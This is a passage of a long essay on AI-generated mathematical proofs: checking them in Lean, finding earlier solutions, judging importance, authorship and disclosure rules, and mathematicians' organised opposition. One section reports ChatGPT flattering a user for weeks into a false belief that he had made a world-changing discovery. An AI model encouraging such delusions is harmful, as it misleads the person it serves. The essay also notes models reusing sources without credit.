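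Checking takes even longer when most papers are wrong. If one in five is correct, specialists who read every paper to the end would spend about 188 hours for each correct proof. They would normally stop at the first fatal error. If they found it after five hours on average, the total would fall to about 58 hours, which is still a lot to ask of volunteers for a result that may not interest them. A short proof takes far less time, since a specialist can read five pages in an afternoon.

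With a formal proof, the expert needs to check only the statement and its definitions. In a talk, the mathematician Emily Riehl proposed that mathematicians should not accept AI-generated text as a proof until a proof assistant has verified it. The Lean community debated this proposal in *Discussion*, a thread Buzzard opened in November 2025. Riehl acknowledged that this is a higher standard than people apply to human proofs, but she argued that a human-written proof comes with more evidence than appears on the page. Readers can often fill in a missing argument, and the theorem is often true even when the proof has a mistake. She added that as mathematical writing becomes easier to produce, authors should take over some of the burden from readers.

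Timothy Chow, another mathematician in the thread, raised two objections. The first was that novices had no hope of formalising whole papers in Lean when two experienced people had struggled for days to prove a fact that an ordinary paper wouldn't bother to prove. The second was that people would lie about using AI if admitting it meant months of work with a proof assistant. The first objection is much weaker now that software can write Lean, but the second still applies to anyone whose proof the software can't formalise. Terence Tao suggested a compromise in which authors formalise only the most intricate part of an argument and justify the rest in the usual way. This would suit mathematicians, but it is less useful to a hobbyist who can't tell which part is most intricate.

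### Allan Brooks

A chatbot can convince someone that they have made a discovery long before an expert is involved, even when there is nothing to check. Over three weeks in May 2025, Allan Brooks came to believe, falsely, that he had found a new mathematical formula and that the future of the world rested in his hands. ChatGPT encouraged him throughout, according to Longreads, which summarises an investigation by Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman for The New York Times. FlowingData's *man convinced of genius by chatbot* (2025) puts the length of the chat at 90,000 words.

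The episode ended when Brooks described his findings to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which told him the chance that they were real was close to zero. Amanda Askell, who works on the behaviour of Anthropic's models, told the reporters that chatbots in long conversations can have difficulty recognising that the conversation has become absurd. Gemini had not spent three weeks agreeing with Brooks, and a fresh model can correct that kind of error quite easily. The warnings about asking other models still apply to proofs, because a fresh model is much less likely to notice one unjustified step in an otherwise competent proof.

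Brooks and Price each had a confident answer from ChatGPT that they could not judge. But Price had asked about a precise statement that others had written down decades earlier, so mathematicians knew exactly what a proof had to show. A theory that someone develops with a chatbot over several weeks may never contain a statement definite enough to prove or refute. An easy precaution, which requires no mathematics, is to ask for such a statement early on and then put it to a model that has no access to the conversation.

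### What still needs someone else

Some non-specialists, such as Wouter van Doorn and Nat Sothanaphan, can check a proof in the ordinary way. Readers may also want a second opinion from a specialist, as they would for a professional's proof.

A person who can't follow the argument can best show that a proof is correct when specialists have already reviewed a Lean statement of the exact problem. If comparator accepts a proof of that statement, the person has established the theorem without anyone needing to read the proof. They still rely on the specialists' judgement, but the specialists made it before the proof existed and had no stake in the answer. Mathematicians have used the DeepMind collection this way to confirm major results, including a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known question about when polynomial maps can be reversed.

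Without a reviewed statement, the hobbyist can show only that some formal statement is true, but they can look for signs that it is the wrong one. They can have a model that hasn't seen the original problem translate the Lean statement into English, then compare the translation with the original. They can also have software prove simple cases with known answers, as the DeepMind collection does with more than 2,000 test statements. A very short proof of a famous conjecture is suspicious, and so is a proof that never uses one of the conditions. The proof of the faulty version of the twin prime conjecture, for instance, ignores N. Even if the statement passes these tests, someone who knows both the problem and Lean still has to approve it. That might take an hour, which is a far more reasonable request than a week.

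A hobbyist who has only a written proof and can't follow it cannot show that it is correct. They can report which model produced it, how often that model makes false claims, and the results of asking other models to find mistakes. By late 2026, such a report could give a specialist a good reason to start reading if the proof was short.

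## Whether the result is new and matters

Lean can certify a theorem that somebody published fifty years ago, or one that nobody will ever use. A non-specialist will find it harder to notice either problem than to establish correctness, because no program can settle whether a result is new or important. A person has to know where to look for an earlier solution, and needs to understand what people in the field are trying to do to judge whether the result matters.

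### Problem 333

Kevin Barreto and Liam Price ran into the first difficulty with problem 333, about sums of sets of whole numbers. They announced a proof at Christmas 2025 and learned within hours that Erdős had settled the problem in 1977. Quanta Magazine reports that Barreto, who was not a beginner in number theory, then asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully and admitted that he had "fallen for this twice now".

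*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reports that, in practice, "open" meant at least one professional mathematician had looked online for a published solution and failed to find one. The label did not imply that anyone had tried to solve the problem. At the end of October 2025, 685 of the site's 1,105 problems were labelled open.

A team led by Google DeepMind already knew that problem 333 had a published solution. Its system had found the solution more than two weeks before Christmas, but the team was still checking its results and had not announced them.

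### Seven hundred "open" problems

Feng, Trinh and colleagues, including Barreto, describe that team's work in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026). Between 2 and 9 December 2025 they ran a research agent called Aletheia on all 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. Aletheia, which writes proofs in ordinary language and has a component that checks them, returned 212 possibly correct answers. A group of mathematicians, mostly from other areas, cut these to 27 for specialists to examine. When a proof was correct but the specialists couldn't tell whether it was new, they asked outside experts.

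| Outcome | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but only for a reading that Erdős did not intend | 50 |
| Too ambiguous to grade | 12 |
| Agent located a published solution | 5 |
| Agent found a proof, and people later found an earlier solution | 4 |
| Agent found an apparently new solution to all or part of the problem | 4 |

A hobbyist with a perfect method for checking proofs would have approved 63 of these answers. If the hobbyist had announced all 63 as new solutions to the intended problems, only four of those claims would have been correct. Most of the mistakes would have come from misread or badly stated problems. But even among the eight intended problems that the agent solved with a proof of its own, four already had a published solution.

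The team had expected checking the proofs to be the hard part, but searching the literature took longer. At one stage they counted nine new solutions, but the number kept falling as they and outside experts found earlier ones, and it fell again after they published. *From Solvers to Research* still gives an earlier tally of five new solutions and eight known ones. It also counts later results, up to the end of June 2026, from the wiki page that tracks AI contributions. Nobody had identified a comparable earlier result for 57 solved problems, but somebody had later found one for another 24, about three in ten of the combined total. Earlier results may still be found for some of the 57.

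Earlier solutions can be hard to find because their authors often weren't thinking about the Erdős problem. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers problem 1089, apparently without its authors noticing. Problem 397 is a variant of a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 1947, Marshall Hall published an example that disproves the conjecture in problem 707, decades before Erdős posed it. Feng and colleagues also list an earlier solution for problem 659, which Benjamin Grayzel had chosen carefully. None of these would turn up in a search for the problem's name. A specialist might remember such a remark, or see that a more general theorem covers the case.

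It is well worth a hobbyist's time to ask a model to search for earlier solutions. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had located published solutions to ten problems on Bloom's list. But a search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that a result is new, so "we searched and found no earlier solution" is a safer announcement than "first".

A result can also be partly new. The AI proof of problem 281 differs from the one in the literature, so it may teach mathematicians something even though they already knew the theorem.

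### Sources that a model doesn't name

A language model trained on mathematical papers can learn a method of proof without keeping any record of where it came from, and later produce the same argument with no citation. Feng and colleagues call this "subconscious plagiarism". They read the logs of Aletheia's reasoning to check that it had not copied the earlier solutions directly, but they couldn't rule out that it had absorbed them in training. Telling a model not to search the internet, as Price did, doesn't rule this out either.

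Several of the early successes probably draw on earlier work. Barreto stresses that the arguments he helped obtain for problems 205, 401, 728 and 729 closely follow earlier human ones. Three of them resemble work by Carl Pomerance. The proof for problem 205 is similar in spirit to a rough argument that Wouter van Doorn, another amateur, had posted in the problem's comments. Someone who can't follow a proof has almost no chance of recognising whose idea it uses.

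Experts can have trouble with this too, as a dispute in the autumn of 2026 shows. It concerned elliptic curves, such as y² = x³ − 2, and the points on them whose coordinates are both fractions. One such point is (3, 5), since 25 = 27 − 2. The tangent there meets the curve again at another such point, (1.29, 0.383). Drawing more lines and reflecting points in the horizontal axis produces all the others, so this curve needs only one starting point and has rank 1. A curve of rank 30 needs 30 independent starting points.

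Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun had held the record for elliptic curve rank, at 29, since 2024. Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over Q of Large Rank* lists a curve of rank at least 30 from 20 August 2026 and one of rank at least 31 from three days later, both credited to Claude with Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell. Bischoff writes in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* that Alpöge and Howell both knew the field well, although they used a fairly simple prompt.

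In October a Mastodon user, theHigherGeometer (2026), passed on a complaint by Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, who thought it unfortunate that someone else had to "reverse engineer the examples found by Claude" to reveal that they used work by Elkies and by Elkies and Klagsbrun. Readers can't easily trace a curve's source from the curve alone. For example, the record curve as of 17 October, found by Elkies, Klagsbrun and Samuel Li, has rank at least 32, and its equation contains just two large numbers, of 71 and 106 digits.

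The complaint needs some qualification. *An elliptic K3 surface X/Q(t) with Mordell-Weil rank 17, I* (2026) is Elkies's account of the surface behind the earlier records. As far as Elkies knew, every curve of rank above 24 found before that summer came from slicing this surface into curves. The paper reports an August check, made before Alpöge and Howell had revealed their method, which found that Claude's two curves were not in the family of slices it studies. So Claude didn't simply pick a member of that family, but it could have used another family or other ideas from the earlier work.

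An unnamed source changes who deserves credit for a result, and it can mean that an apparently new method is a new use of an old one. It doesn't affect whether a theorem is true or how high a curve's rank is. A hobbyist who publishes a proof that relies on one may take credit from someone they have never heard of.

### What makes a result matter

Terence Tao, who set up the wiki page on AI contributions, cautions that the Erdős problems differ in difficulty by orders of magnitude and that nobody had seriously tried some of them. We can therefore infer little about a problem's difficulty or importance from its age. Feng and colleagues' specialists thought that none of the four apparently new solutions was enough for a research paper by itself, and that some were at the level of student exercises. They saw mild wider interest in only one, problem 1051, which people and AI systems later generalised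 in a paper.

The same doubt applies to other lists. *OEIS Open* suggests that most of its 492 conjectures have received little attention. Zhi-Wei Sun, a prolific mathematician, proposed 37 percent of them, and 47 percent concern sequences whose entries in the encyclopedia have no links or references.

Mathematicians have no agreed scale for importance. Tao, in *What is good mathematics?*, gives a long list of qualities that good work can have, and thinks the variety is healthy. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) counts 21 and points out that all but one, rigour, are somewhat subjective. Proof assistants can help only with that one. Several of the others bear directly on a solved problem:

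- Technique: the proof introduces a tool, or uses an existing one with unusual skill.
- Discovery: the result reveals an unexpected phenomenon or a connection between subjects.
- Insight: the argument simplifies something that had looked complicated, or shows that several facts have one cause.
- Usefulness: other people can apply the lemma or method again and again.

The unit distance result does well on most of these. The model applied algebraic number theory to a geometric question where nobody had made it work before. Mathematicians soon improved the result, and four of them, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another old Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of sets of real numbers. The solution to problem 1196 also gave mathematicians a method they could use elsewhere. The solution to problem 397, however, is a simple counterexample, and people had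 already set essentially the same question as an exercise for talented teenagers.

A result's importance can take decades to become clear. Tao's main example is Szemerédi's theorem. Erdős and Paul Turán conjectured in 1936 that any set containing a positive share of the whole numbers must include evenly spaced runs, such as 3, 7, 11, of every length. Few people need the answer itself, but Endre Szemerédi's 1975 proof contained a lemma about large networks that became a standard tool, and later proofs connected the question with ergodic theory and Fourier analysis. Ben Green and Tao then used the theorem to show that the primes also contain such runs of every length.

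A specialist in 1936 couldn't have predicted all of this, so expert opinion about a new result is partly a forecast. Specialists still have much better grounds for that forecast, because they know which methods have failed on similar problems and which other questions need the same tool. Feng and colleagues conclude that a non-mathematician or a program may establish that a solution is correct, but only an expert can accurately judge its significance.

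A hobbyist can rely to some extent on an expert's earlier judgement of whether a problem matters. In *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, Anderson (2026) gives a mocking recipe for research by prompt, which starts with an open problem that a respected mathematician liked enough to publicise. The mathematician's interest is some evidence that the answer matters. This evidence is weaker for the Erdős problems, because Erdős posed thousands. It is weaker still when someone posed a problem to encourage a new method and a model solves it with an old one.

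### When solutions are plentiful

Until 2026, an important open problem was usually one that many people had failed to solve, and solving it established a mathematician's reputation. OpenAI says that almost all of the results in its 6 October release of 722 papers came from a single agent given a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Leech and colleagues found that 42 percent came with a complete Lean certificate. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen.

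Most of the questions were not obscure. Xiaolei Wu, one of the mathematicians whose reactions Proofs and Prompts collected, found almost all the major open problems in group theory in the section on that field. Wu had tried one of them many times with ChatGPT without success. As a specialist, Wu knew the problem mattered but lacked a strong enough model or enough computing time.

The release also shows how quickly a single result can lose value. One paper proved in October that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. This means the number of primes below x can differ from the predicted value by at most roughly x^(7/8), or about 10²¹ when x = 10²⁴. Alpöge and Claude proved the full Riemann hypothesis 45 days later, which lowered the limit to roughly the square root of x, or 10¹² in the same example. Anyone who needed only the October theorem's statement could now use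 a much stronger one. The October proof also contained a new sieve, a device for estimating how many numbers avoid given divisors, which may still be useful.

The Association for Human Mathematics objected that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) jokingly imagines G. H. Hardy saying the same to Ramanujan, whose unrequested identities turned out to be extraordinary. Aaronson is right that a result can matter even if nobody asked for it. But Aaronson also expects practical uses to follow if and when mathematicians understand the ideas in the papers, which would take a lot of work because there are 722 of them.

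Noga Alon of Princeton, who estimates that he has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, has stopped working on them. "Once AI started to solve them, there is no point anymore," he told Quanta Magazine. His decision is evidence about what solving such a problem now means to an expert, but it doesn't show whether the theorems are worth having. Van Doorn feels differently, and compares doing mathematics to playing the piano, which people enjoy even though a machine could play better.

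The change goes well beyond the Erdős problems. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the best single year had four. At the same pace, the other 68 would be resolved in about 13 months, though the easier ones were presumably resolved first. Mentions measure attention, which is only a rough guide to importance, and a company that wants publicity has a reason to target the most-mentioned problems. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) quotes Tao's warning, from his lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians, that AI companies' financial incentives make such measures especially easy to distort.

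### Whether good questions become scarce

Tao (2026) wrote in September that mathematicians and AI systems are using up the good open problems as if they were a non-renewable resource. Anyone can produce unlimited new questions, such as asking for an extremely distant digit of pi, but most of them teach nobody anything because they lead nowhere or are far too easy or too hard for existing methods.

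If proofs are easy to produce and good questions are hard to find, a good question becomes the more valuable contribution. Someone who copies a question from a list hasn't made that contribution. At Adamczewski and Bloom's budget of $300 per problem, a company could try all 645 open Erdős problems for about $194,000, without choosing among them. Finding good questions is closer to what Nicholas Williams described in response to the October release: grappling with a subject and thinking about what its good conjectures should be.

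Models may come to do some of this as well. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) has language models compare problems in pairs and combines the results into a ranking of importance, with a warning that it does not represent expert consensus. But its criteria include historical fame and wider recognition, which a new question can't have. Such a ranking is therefore more useful for finding well-known problems than for identifying new ones that could become as important as Szemerédi's theorem.

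A non-specialist can still ask a good question, as David Smith did about the hat. Models also make it easier to discard bad questions. If a model answers one in ten minutes with a routine argument, the question was probably too easy for anyone to learn much from it, and the person can change it and try again. If the model fails, the question may be deep or hopeless, and the person will usually need a specialist to tell them which.

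## How authorship is assigned in practice

Someone who wants to publish a correct, new and interesting proof still has to settle whose names go on the paper. Journals and preprint sites mostly wrote their rules for researchers who use AI as a tool. A model can't be an author under these rules because it can't take responsibility for the work, but a person who can't check the proof may not be able to take responsibility for it either.

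### Why a model can't be an author

The American Mathematical Society, which publishes several leading journals, has adopted a February 2023 statement from the Committee on Publication Ethics, an advisory body for publishers. The society's *Use of Artificial Intelligence*, as it stood in May 2024, excludes AI tools from authorship because they can't take responsibility for the submitted work and, since they aren't legal entities, can't declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright. People who use such tools must disclose which ones they used and how, and they remain fully responsible for everything in the paper.

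The London Mathematical Society's *Artificial Intelligence*, updated in November 2025, gives a similar reason, that AI tools can't be "accountable for all aspects of the work". Authors must check a paper's accuracy before submitting it and declare any use of AI, including to generate ideas and to construct or verify proofs. The society also considers it misconduct for a referee to upload a manuscript to an AI tool, so if only models have read a hobbyist's proof, the referee has to be the first person to read it.

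The International Mathematical Union, the worldwide federation of national mathematical bodies, supports the same principle. It announced its endorsement of the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) on 2 June 2026, the day the declaration came out (Sorger, 2026, *The IMU endorses the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*). Under the declaration, responsibility for correctness and for citing earlier work "remains exclusively with the human authors". The declaration also recommends that mathematicians welcome newcomers from other disciplines and make the field's standards clear to them. Its recommendations aren't binding on journals.

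### Posting on arXiv

Most mathematicians post their preprints on arXiv, a free website. arXiv lets authors use AI as a tool, but everyone who signs a paper takes responsibility for all of it, however they produced it. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a penalty for authors who clearly haven't checked a model's output. They can't post for a year, and after that a reputable peer-reviewed venue must accept each of their papers before arXiv will take it, according to the statement quoted by FlowingData (2026). Tay points out that Dietterich announced this in a thread on X, not on a formal arXiv page, but considers it genuine policy because Dietterich also explained it to Nature.

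arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that the penalty requires "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as citations of papers that don't exist. A hobbyist who posts a tidy proof that nobody has read breaks the same principle without leaving such evidence. As models make fewer obvious errors, the penalty will probably apply to fewer unread papers.

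Since 21 January 2026, a university email address has no longer been enough to post a first paper on arXiv. Under its *Math Endorsement* rules, a first-time submitter needs an endorsement from an established author, unless they have both an institutional email address and a claim to an earlier arXiv paper that a co-author submitted. A hobbyist without such an address could therefore co-author a paper with professionals and still need an endorser to submit the next one. Endorsers don't have to check the proof, but they are supposed to turn away anyone who doesn't know the basic facts of the field, which could exclude a hobbyist with an excellent proof.

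On 1 October arXiv also began to limit how often anyone can submit, to two papers a month according to Gooding (2026). *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) describes the limit as a stopgap. arXiv had received 40,363 submissions in September, nearly twice as many as in September 2024, and they had generated almost 9,000 support tickets. The limit makes little difference to a hobbyist with one good proof, but someone with a model's purported solutions to 20 problems would need ten months to post them separately.

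### A person who can't check the proof

A hobbyist can easily meet the legal requirements for authorship, since any adult can sign a copyright form, declare a conflict of interest and accept a ban from arXiv. A hobbyist can also take responsibility for the work if that only means accepting the blame for a wrong proof, but may not be able to if it also means being able to say where the proof goes wrong.

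Several mathematicians expect an author to understand the work as well as take responsibility for it. Acuaviva and Acuaviva (2026), in *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild*, used ChatGPT to prove five new results about Banach spaces, which are vector spaces with a suitable notion of length. They would reserve authorship for people who understand a result well enough to "explain it, defend it, and correct it when necessary". Pavel Etingof of MIT sets an even higher standard in *Use of AI in mathematical research* (2026), a guide for students. He tells them to rewrite any AI output in their own way and to be able to explain everything in the paper on the spot.

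When a reader writes to say that an argument in the paper doesn't work, an author who understands the proof can answer the objection, repair the argument or concede the point. A hobbyist who doesn't can forward the message to the model and send back its reply, which the reader could have got directly. The reply may well be right, but the hobbyist can't tell whether it answers the objection.

A formal proof gives the hobbyist a better answer. If specialists have already reviewed the Lean statement and comparator accepts the proof, the hobbyist can say that the theorem is true regardless of any error on page 7. This arguably meets the London Mathematical Society's requirement to check accuracy, at least for the theorem. But it doesn't show that the written argument is correct. In one case, the authors found that Aristotle had silently repaired a faulty rule. A formal proof also wouldn't satisfy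 Etingof, since the hobbyist still couldn't explain anything.

The stronger test, applied strictly, would also exclude some professionals. Mathematicians often write papers with people from other fields, and one author may not be able to defend another's section. David Smith is the first author of the paper on the hat, and few people would want to remove his name if he couldn't defend every case in the computer search. It would be reasonable to require that at least one author can answer for each part of a paper. A hobbyist who signs alone usually can't meet even this weaker requirement, but could still post the text as a candidate proof, clearly labelled as unchecked. Acuaviva and Acuaviva recommend such labels for any public collection of unverified AI attempts.

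### Does a co-author solve the problem?

If a co-author understands the proof, readers have someone to ask, which removes the main objection to the paper. Liam Price couldn't check the proof in the paper on problem 1196, but his co-authors included Lichtman and Tao, who could explain it.

Adding a specialist as co-author doesn't remove the hobbyist's own responsibility, because arXiv holds every listed author responsible for the whole paper. If the specialist left in a reference that a model had invented, both could lose the right to post. The hobbyist's claim to authorship also has to rest on what the hobbyist contributed, not on the specialist's understanding. If the hobbyist only pasted in a problem and forwarded the answer, a co-author makes the paper respectable but doesn't increase the hobbyist's contribution.

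The arrangement can also be unfair to the specialist. During the Navier–Stokes dispute, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster said that OpenAI had offered to let him write the article about its AI-generated proof. theHigherGeometer (2026) thought this amounted either to "laundering the proof" or to leaving Buckmaster with all the work of digesting it, and that OpenAI's employees should do that work.

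A hobbyist who brings a proof to a specialist could face either complaint. Laundering means hiding where a proof came from, so authors can avoid it by stating plainly that a model produced the argument. The complaint about work is harder to answer. OpenAI can hire mathematicians to digest its proofs, while most hobbyists have to ask for a favour. Spending an afternoon reading a proof is a small favour, but turning more than a hundred pages of model output into a proper article is, in theHigherGeometer's words, "a monumental and thankless effort". A specialist who does that has a better claim to authorship than the hobbyist who sent the proof.

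### Names outside the author list

Contributors can be recognised without being listed as authors. Bloom's page on problem 1196 names the model that solved it and, in brackets, the person who prompted it. The August paper on the zeta function reverses the usual arrangement by naming a model as its author and describing the people's work in a credit note. This conflicts with both societies' journal rules.

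*Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* does not list as authors the two specialists who proposed four of its five problems. Tomasz Kania and Kevin Beanland each proposed two and wrote about the background to them, and the paper credits both by name. Its only authors are Antonio and Pablo Acuaviva, who ran the model, checked the proofs and rewrote them. Antonio Acuaviva also proposed the fifth problem. By this standard, choosing a problem isn't enough for authorship, even when an expert does it for good mathematical reasons. A hobbyist who copies a problem from a list would need to have contributed something else to qualify.

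Running the model is a possible basis for authorship, but the Acuavivas did much more than that. They write that the model supplied the mathematical content of the proofs, and they base their claim to authorship on checking, editing and taking responsibility. A hobbyist who can't do those things has only run the model, which the Acuavivas don't rely on for their claim. The credit on Bloom's page therefore seems to describe Price's contribution better than an equal place among eight authors does. But Price's coauthors on the 1196 paper were free to be generous, and an alphabetical list doesn't claim that everyone contributed equally.

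OpenAI chose another arrangement for the unit distance result in May 2026. Quanta Magazine reports that the paper with the original solution listed only "OpenAI" as its author. A companion paper by nine mathematicians commented on the proof's correctness and importance and presented a streamlined human version.

A company, unlike a model, is a legal entity that can hold copyright, withdraw a paper and be sued. Naming a company as the author therefore avoids the American Mathematical Society's legal objection to AI authors. But it conflicts with the Leiden declaration, which reserves credit and responsibility for humans within the mathematical community, and it doesn't identify a person who can explain the argument. The companion paper largely made up for the lack of such a person, because readers could take questions about the mathematics to nine named experts. It couldn't explain how the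 model had reached the proof, and Fanatical Futurist's *Mathematicians raise the alarm of AI threats to profession as tech encroaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't disclose information about its prompts or training data.

OpenAI and Price both relied on independent experts to examine and explain their proofs, because neither could establish a proof's standing with mathematicians just by announcing it. Price also shared his whole conversation with the model, so readers know more about how his proof was produced than about how OpenAI's was.

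### Incentives to hide the model's part

Disclosure rules depend on authors telling the truth, and they may have reasons not to. Acuaviva and Acuaviva argue that if mathematicians automatically value a theorem less because AI helped find it, and hidden help remains hard to detect, they will penalize people who disclose the help and reward those who hide it. The temptation to hide it is greatest for people early in their careers, who may get or lose a job because of one or two results.

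A little arithmetic shows how strong the incentive could be. Suppose a paper earns 1 unit of credit if readers believe that people wrote it unaided, and *c* units if its authors disclose that a model found the proof. An author who hides this has a probability *p* of being found out, and then loses all credit for the paper and a further *L* units in reputation. On average, hiding it earns

(1 − *p*) − *pL*.

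If *c* is 0.5 and *p* is 0.1, an author does better by being honest only if *L* is greater than 4, so exposure would have to involve a loss of reputation worth more than the credit for four papers. If *c* is 0.9, any loss of reputation is enough. Mathematicians have other reasons to be honest, but a community that halves the credit for disclosed AI use relies heavily on them.

Acuaviva and Acuaviva also warn that researchers might keep their best ideas away from AI for fear of "losing" the result if the model makes the decisive step, and good problems would stay open longer. They propose judging a theorem by its mathematical content, regardless of how people found it, while still requiring authors to describe the process and take responsibility for the result. They have an interest in this proposal, since they think several of their own AI-generated results could have supported separate papers.

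Guo's subtraction would also remove the incentive, but only if readers can tell what a standard tool could have done, and they often can't. Etingof's position is closer to the Acuavivas'. He tells students that they will get full credit for a paper's results even if AI helped with some of the proofs, but that they must also take full responsibility. A hobbyist who can't take that responsibility can't use this argument to claim full credit.

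Hobbyists can also have an incentive to overstate the model's role. Few people would believe that someone without mathematical training had written a difficult proof alone, so a hobbyist gains little by hiding their use of a model. A proof attracts more attention if a model found it without help, which gives the hobbyist a reason to leave out hints from a friend, corrections from a forum or dozens of failed runs. Disclosing human help is therefore as important in a hobbyist's paper as disclosing the AI's.

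### What a useful disclosure contains

In *The AI Research Assistant* (2026), Bui-Thanh describes using AI to extend formulas for the error in Hermite quadrature, a method of approximating integrals. A footnote names Claude and ChatGPT without versions, and the text calls them only "AI platforms" because Bui-Thanh considers it irrelevant which was which. Bui-Thanh reports that one platform proved a basic fact correctly at once, while the other's first proof was wrong. Later, one platform gave a formula with missing factorials and another gave the correct one. Readers can't tell which system made either mistake, so they can't use these observations to decide which to trust.

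Bui-Thanh is much more exact about the writing. According to another footnote, Claude converted the first draft to the magazine's format, reorganised it and rewrote the abstract and introduction, and Bui-Thanh then reviewed every sentence Claude had drafted. Only the account of which system did the mathematics is vague, but that's what another researcher would most want to know.

Acuaviva and Acuaviva name the model they used, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and publish its original outputs on a website. Readers can find out who proposed each of the five problems and how much of the model's proof survived. The outputs for four problems were essentially correct, although the model sometimes misattributed a theorem, made a small error or labelled a step "immediate" when it still needed checking. The fifth output had the right overall structure and most of the details, but it only sketched some parts and used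 some terms before defining them. People had to reorganise that proof and complete the missing parts.

They also say what they haven't checked. The model found two quite different proofs for the first problem. The paper includes only the one they verified by hand, and the other is on the website as part of the record. None of the proofs has been formally checked in Lean. These admissions take little effort and help readers decide how much to rely on each argument.

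A hobbyist can write an equally exact disclosure without understanding the proof. "AI tools assisted with this work" would be true of almost any paper. The person in the earlier example, who gave 50 problems to a model, could write something like this instead:

"I gave 50 open problems to the model named below between 3 and 9 November, using the prompt in the appendix. It returned claimed solutions to 20, and this is the only proof that survived criticism by fresh runs of the same model. I cannot follow it. The second author has read all of it and rewritten it, and will answer questions about it. We searched for earlier solutions but did not check sources in Russian or Hungarian."

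The number of attempts lets readers judge how much luck was involved, and the remark about the second author shows them whom to ask. The last sentence matters because models often use other people's ideas without crediting them. The Leiden declaration asks authors to try to find these sources and, if they can't attribute an idea satisfactorily, to say so explicitly in the paper. A hobbyist who can't recognise whose method a proof uses can at least follow that advice.

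### Organised opposition

On 11 September 2026, 25 Fields medallists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration objecting to the way AI was entering their subject. A week later it had more than 7,000 signatures, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Tim Gowers explained publicly why he hadn't signed. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied that mathematicians' idea of a valid proof has always changed, and that it might take "a village of mathematicians" to understand what an AI system produces, as it already does for some human proofs.

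The Association for Human Mathematics goes further by asking its members to change what they do. Its founding announcement of 12 September, Proofs and Prompts' *The Association for Human Mathematics* (2026), asks them to commit publicly not to take jobs at AI companies and not to publish anything that a model has written. They can also commit to not using AI in core mathematical activities. Anyone can join for free. Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l'IA d'OpenAI* (2026) reports that the association had 1,008 members by 21 October, 654 of whom do their research without AI.

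The Association for Human Mathematics mainly criticizes companies. On its website, it accuses the industry of using mathematics to advertise its products regardless of the consequences for the discipline. In its *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), it called the publication of over 700 files at once "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. A hobbyist who produces one proof with ChatGPT is hardly comparable, but the association also objects to the automated production of mathematics in general, arguing that people develop expertise by writing and thinking carefully. It also complains of an "explosion in AI-coauthored submissions" to journals.

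Read literally, the two required commitments would still let a member rewrite a hobbyist's proof in their own words and publish it. A member who had also made the third commitment would probably refuse. A thousand people are a small part of the profession, so most hobbyists could look elsewhere for a co-author, although the choice may be narrow in a specialised field. The association could have a wider effect through its working group on journal policies. A journal that adopted the second commitment as a rule would reject any paper containing text written by a model, even if a specialist had checked every line.
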